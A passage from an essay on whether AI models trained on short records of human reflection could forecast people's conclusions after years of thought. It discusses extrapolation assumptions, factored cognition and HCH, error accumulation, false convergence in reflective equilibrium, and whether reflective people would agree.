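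By the end, the two sides agreed that some length of thought, x minutes, may include every kind of thing that can happen in 1,000 days of thinking, but that they didn't know what x is. If x is ten, the model only needs more steps, but if x is half a million, or about a year, ten-minute records could leave out most of what matters.

### The argument in six premises

The questioner's argument concerns what a person would think after a stated time. Anyone who wants to use the forecast as a guide to what is right also has to assume that the person's views settle somewhere worthwhile. The full argument then has six premises:

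1. Long reflection repeats the same kind of step as short reflection.
2. Training teaches the model that step, and not just which answers people typically give.
3. The states of mind that people reach later stay within what training covered.
4. Errors get repaired instead of compounding.
5. Reflection converges, and the model learns to predict where.
6. The view that people converge on is worth having.

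A forecast could be right even if some of these assumptions are false. If reflection leads to the same view from almost any state, most errors in predicting the intermediate states won't change the predicted endpoint. A model that predicts the endpoint directly doesn't simulate the later states, although it still has to learn where they lead.

### Whether long thought repeats the steps of short thought

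The first premise holds at the level of physics, because neurons follow the same laws on day 1,000 as in the first minute. But developers have questions, transcripts and answers rather than records of every neuron, and at that level the steps can change. For example, someone who spends a year learning statistics can then draw conclusions in one step that she couldn't have drawn before.

If we count her new skills as part of her state, the rule stays the same and the premise about steps holds. But the model then has to predict how she thinks from records of people who lack those skills, which makes the premise about familiar states harder to satisfy.

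Thought may have the same structure at every length. To multiply 12 by 17 in their heads, many people split the problem into two easier ones, 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, and add the results. Someone choosing a present for a friend might ask what the friend's hobbies are, and then what the friend has complained about recently. In longer projects, people also seem to alternate between posing smaller questions and answering them.

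The looped networks that followed chains of relations are the closest tested case. One of them correctly applied its learned step at a point in the chain that no training example had reached. But the researchers had designed the task so that every step had the same form, and nobody has shown that the steps of reflection all have the same form.

Other people also influence how a person's views change over three years. Vaniver (2019), a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, notes that moral reasoning depends on an accumulation of culture larger than any one person. A forecaster would have to predict both which parts of that culture someone will come across and how she will respond.

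Developers could look for thresholds, the points in reflection where something new starts to happen, by training models on records of one, ten, 100 and 1,000 minutes and testing them all on the longest records. If models trained on 100 minutes did as well as those trained on 1,000, this would suggest that little new happens between those lengths. There must be at least one threshold near the start, because a model trained only on the first moment of thought would probably learn only to read questions. The experiment couldn't rule out another threshold after the longest record, such as the point when people begin to doubt a lifelong assumption.

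### Learning the step or the typical answer

A model can predict ten-minute answers well without learning how people reach them. When Evans and colleagues predicted slow judgments from quick ones, the most accurate method when given all the data was a regression that ignored who was answering. It could use what most people said about a question, but that doesn't help when nobody has collected slow answers to the question.

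If every training example has the same thinking time, training also doesn't teach the model to connect its time setting with thinking. Recording each person's view at several times would help, as intermediate targets did for the robot models, but the model could still learn a fixed cutoff beyond the longest recorded time.

A good reply to worries about short records is that ten-minute examples would be at most a tiny fraction of the training data. Most of the rest would be ordinary text and code, some of it the result of very long thought. A research paper can take a year, and three years of reflection is only three times as long.

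This makes the extrapolation look less extreme, but a paper usually reports only the endpoint of its author's thinking, not the starting state. Published conclusions are also a biased sample. Someone who thinks about a question for a year and returns to her first opinion is less likely to write about it, so a model trained on published work may overestimate how often long thought changes people's minds.

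Diaries, letters and successive books by the same author are better evidence, because they show one person's views years apart. A model that learned from enough of them would have a training horizon of decades. It would still have to extrapolate from people who write a lot to people who don't, and from old questions to new ones.

Current language models have already trained on a great deal of such text, but so far they have been poor at predicting which comments would persuade a particular person, and their simulated Korean citizens reached the wrong majority view. Further training on real discussions made one model's simulated groups more realistic, so the models may be able to predict how people change their minds better than they do by default.

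### States of mind missing from short records

The climate emulator ACE2.5 could run far past its training horizon because its short examples, drawn from decades of weather, covered most of the states it would later reach.

Developers could collect records of reflection in the same way, by recording ten minutes of thought from people at every stage, including some who have worked on a question for decades. A recording of a philosopher in her twentieth year on a problem would capture a late state, so the training horizon could stay at ten minutes while the states covered a lifetime of thinking. This is probably the strongest form of the optimistic argument, and it doesn't require waiting three years for data.

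The comparison with weather fails in two ways. An emulator receives a fairly complete description of the atmosphere, whereas a ten-minute transcript reveals only a small part of what twenty years of work have left in someone's mind. Late states also exist only for questions that people have already thought about for a long time. Nobody has spent twenty years considering a proposal for government by AI that appeared last week, yet a forecast would be most valuable for questions like this. When nothing in the training data resembled the new conditions, some emulators predicted that the land would cool as the oceans warmed.

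Written summaries could keep the late stages of a long reflection more like the early ones. The model would simulate ten minutes of thought, write a page about where the person stands, and start the next ten minutes from that page alone. The research agent IterResearch works this way, though its runs averaged only about 2.5 times its training limit.

Over three years, the page would go through about 158,000 rewrites. If each rewrite has a one in 100,000 chance of losing a particular consideration for good, that consideration has a 21% chance of surviving to the end. If the chance of losing it is one in 10,000, its chance of surviving is about one in seven million. The model could keep an archive of everything it has deleted, but the simulated person would need a reason to look there.

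### Splitting a long question among short thinkers

Developers could avoid long runs by breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done in a short run. Ought calls this factored cognition. In Paul Christiano's idealized version, HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), a person has limited time to answer a question but can pass smaller questions to copies of herself, who can pass on still smaller ones.

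If everyone has ten minutes and asks ten questions, a tree with six levels contains 111,111 people and about two years of thought. An answer from the bottom reaches the top in five hand-offs, while a chain with the same total thinking time needs more than 100,000, so errors have far fewer chances to accumulate in the tree.

However, the person at the top has time for only a few rounds of questions and answers, which matters if good questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose each answer increases her understanding of a problem by 10%. Twenty answers would multiply it by 6.7. Someone thinking alone for years might gain only 0.1% from each question, but 20,000 questions would multiply their understanding by about 480 million. Real understanding isn't a single number and doesn't grow this smoothly. Still, if a problem needs thousands of rounds, even perfect answers from her helpers won't be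 enough. She could ask them what to ask next, but finding the right question may be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

Passing everything on in writing also loses information. A helper who doesn't know the whole problem may leave out the most important finding. Intuitions that take hundreds of examples to develop don't fit into a short message. In one version of HCH, people can return to the same helper and refer others to her, which reduces the loss of context but doesn't give anyone more time to learn.

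Experiments with people ran into related limits. In the Relay Game, participants worked on a task one after another for ten minutes each, and a player could need all ten minutes just to read and understand a complex task. Ought (2019) reported that it had switched from breaking up tasks to breaking up the evaluation of experts' work. More than 60 participants were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on its experiments, in which judges could read only 650 characters. Ought was also exploring whether language models could split up questions automatically, and had reached 30% accuracy on a collection of complex web questions.

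The switch doesn't show that factored cognition fails. One defender of the approach had never expected a small group to solve hard textbook exercises this way without extra techniques, and pointed to larger trees, automatic splitting and reuse of earlier answers. The million-move Towers of Hanoi solution shows that splitting can work on a very long task when someone knows in advance how to divide it.

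HCH also changes what the model forecasts, from what one person would conclude after three years to what many ten-minute thinkers would conclude together, which may be better or worse. This might not matter to someone who wants a good answer, and users could check any single ten-minute step against a real person. But it does matter to someone who wants to know what she herself would think after three years, because HCH doesn't forecast that.

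### Errors that a simulated person can't notice

If errors are never repaired, a chain of 158,000 ten-minute rounds has an even chance of avoiding them only if the chance of an error in each round is at most about 1 in 228,000. The optimistic argument therefore depends heavily on repair. People reread, reconsider and ask their friends, and a model trained on records of this could learn to do the same.

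But a simulated person can only correct mistakes that a real person would notice. She may look up a statistic she has misremembered, but if the model has made her slightly too agreeable, nothing will seem wrong to her, because she will judge everything with that same agreeableness. This may partly explain why simulated citizens who started with opposite views ended up with roughly the same ones, often outside the range of real public opinion.

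Researchers could train a model of reflection on its own rollouts, as was done with ACE2.5. They would have it simulate an hour of a person's thought, then compare the result with what she really said. This might keep the simulation thinking like a person, but it is harder to keep it thinking like that particular person, because it can drift from her views to someone else's while remaining realistic at every step.

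A model might also signal when its forecasts become unreliable. Step-doubling, which compares one long forecast with two shorter ones, could provide a warning. The model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right could too, although language models tend to be overconfident. The model could also compare each simulated state with its training data and stop when it found nothing similar. It might then predict what someone would think after a month of reflection but make no prediction for longer periods.

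Such warnings wouldn't catch a model that had learned the wrong rule. On a question that takes longer to settle, a model with a 50-round cutoff works through 50 familiar rounds and gives no warning, because it never reaches an unfamiliar state. A second forecast that starts where the first ends could expose the cutoff, but only if the first predicts enough of the person's state of mind for the model to continue from there.

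### False convergence

Suppose a person's views do settle and the model predicts them correctly. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that the settled views may still be bad. People in reflective equilibrium stop revising their moral views because those views give them no reason to change any further. The final views are therefore tested only against themselves. The values people began with influence how their views change but play no part in deciding whether to stop.

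Errors make a bad stopping point more likely. Armstrong's example is a person who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom. Balancing the two is difficult, and dropping one makes everything easier. Once she has dropped it, she probably won't take it up again, because her remaining views give her no reason to. She could also become so attached to one vision of the future that she overrides all her objections to it.

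Suppose that, in each month of reflection, such a person has a 1% chance of finding a view that reconciles the two values and a 2% chance of dropping one, and that both outcomes are permanent. After three years, about a third of people like her are still undecided, and two-thirds of those who have settled have dropped a value. After thirty years, almost everyone has settled, and the proportion who have dropped a value is still two-thirds of those who have settled. A perfect forecaster would report these endpoints accurately, and in market making no argument would shift the estimate.

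Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: reducing errors in the process, working out most of the right values in advance, staying close to the starting point, and learning to recognize and avoid bad endpoints. Staying close is the easiest for a forecaster, who could predict the result of a month of thought instead of three years, but it gives up any improvements that take longer than a month.

A bad endpoint can be hard to recognize. A reader suggested that resolving an inconsistency should never make a person's morality less complex, which would rule out dropping a value. Another reader replied with the example of someone who has different moral rules for people of different races. Replacing these with a single set of rules would make the person's morality simpler, and most people would call that an improvement.

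Other readers doubted that there is an endpoint, because values adapt to the society people live in and societies keep changing. On this view, it makes more sense to decide how the process of change should go than to look for its final state. Existing studies of deliberation are too short to settle the matter.

### Whether reflective people would agree

A settled view is a better guide for a whole society if different people would settle on the same one. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and a co-author doubt that most people would converge on the right moral view and act on it, even under reasonably good conditions.

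People already agree on a lot, such as the value of health and wealth. The essay attributes much of this agreement to such things being useful for almost any goal, and some to pressure to conform. It also compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles even a small difference in direction puts them far apart.

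The essay suggests that reflection may be at least partly a random walk. In a purely random walk, the typical distance between two people's views grows with the square root of the time. After three years, it would be about 400 times as large as after ten minutes. This would not happen if something kept drawing people back towards the same view, but close agreement after ten minutes doesn't show that anything does.

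Advanced AI could remove many of the factual mistakes and reasoning errors that cause some of today's moral disagreements. Forethought expects differences to remain, because ethics has many free parameters, or questions that facts and consistency don't settle. Two people who both conclude that only total happiness matters could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently.

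People also have to choose how to reflect. They must decide how much weight to give their first intuitions compared with a simple theory, how to resolve conflicts between their preferences, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Some would only accept reflection that starts from their religion. To predict what someone would conclude, a forecaster therefore needs to know which method that person would use, because the forecast may be different for each method.

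Whether people come to agree, and whether they accept their own conclusions, depends a lot on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, agreement is more likely, but the truth may seem so alien that people refuse to act on it or prefer not to learn it. If there aren't, people have less reason to agree, though also less reason to reject what they conclude.

Even a correct forecast of what someone would conclude after an enormous amount of thought might not persuade her, because the argument that would eventually convince her may mean little to her now. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

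The essay sets a high standard for agreement because it assumes that even small moral differences could lose most of the future's potential value. Many practical questions require much less agreement. People with quite different values might all reject the same badly designed government, and predicting this could be useful long before they agreed about happiness.

### Forecasting a spread of conclusions

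If no single endpoint exists, a model could forecast how often reflection would lead to each conclusion. It would simulate the same person many times, varying the order of the arguments, the people she talks to and the method she uses. She might support a proposal in 70% of runs and oppose it in 30%. Forethought expects that advanced AI will eventually let each person run billions of such simulations from different starting points.

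Climate models already forecast long-run statistics this way. Participants in the 2019 forum thread disagreed about whether moral change is predictable enough for anything similar. One had come to think it results from unstable social dynamics, in which the virtues people compete to display change unpredictably. Another thought long-run trends were fairly predictable, such as richer societies turning against slavery and torture. The first replied that Russia and China had adopted communism while extremely poor. Both could be partly right if the broad direction is easier to forecast than particular upheavals.

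A forecast of the spread would be especially useful for deciding how much to rely on reflection. If nearly all runs agree, the conclusion doesn't depend much on luck, but an even split gives people a reason to avoid irreversible decisions. Knowing where different groups would end up could also help them reach a compromise. In one of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, and those who want to maximize total wellbeing get all other reachable galaxies.

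However, the spread can depend on events too rare to learn from short records. In the example of the two values, a person has a 2% chance each month of dropping a value and a 1% chance of reconciling both, or about one in 216,000 and one in 432,000 for each ten minutes of thought. A million ten-minute records would contain about five cases of dropping a value and two of reconciling both. That is too few to estimate reliably how many people end up with each view, even if the transcripts showed clearly when these changes happened.

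Runs can also agree because they share the model's biases. In one experiment, the simulated groups lost much more of their diversity than the human groups did. Developers could check the forecasts against a few weeks of real deliberation by many people, to see whether conclusions given a 70% probability are reached about 70% of the time. A single person's reflection can't provide this check because it happens only once.

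The developer also has to choose which runs to count. If a person would support a proposal after reflecting alone but oppose it after discussing it with others, the overall figure depends on how many runs of each kind the developer includes. Reporting the results separately for each method would at least let the person see where they differ and decide which method she trusts.
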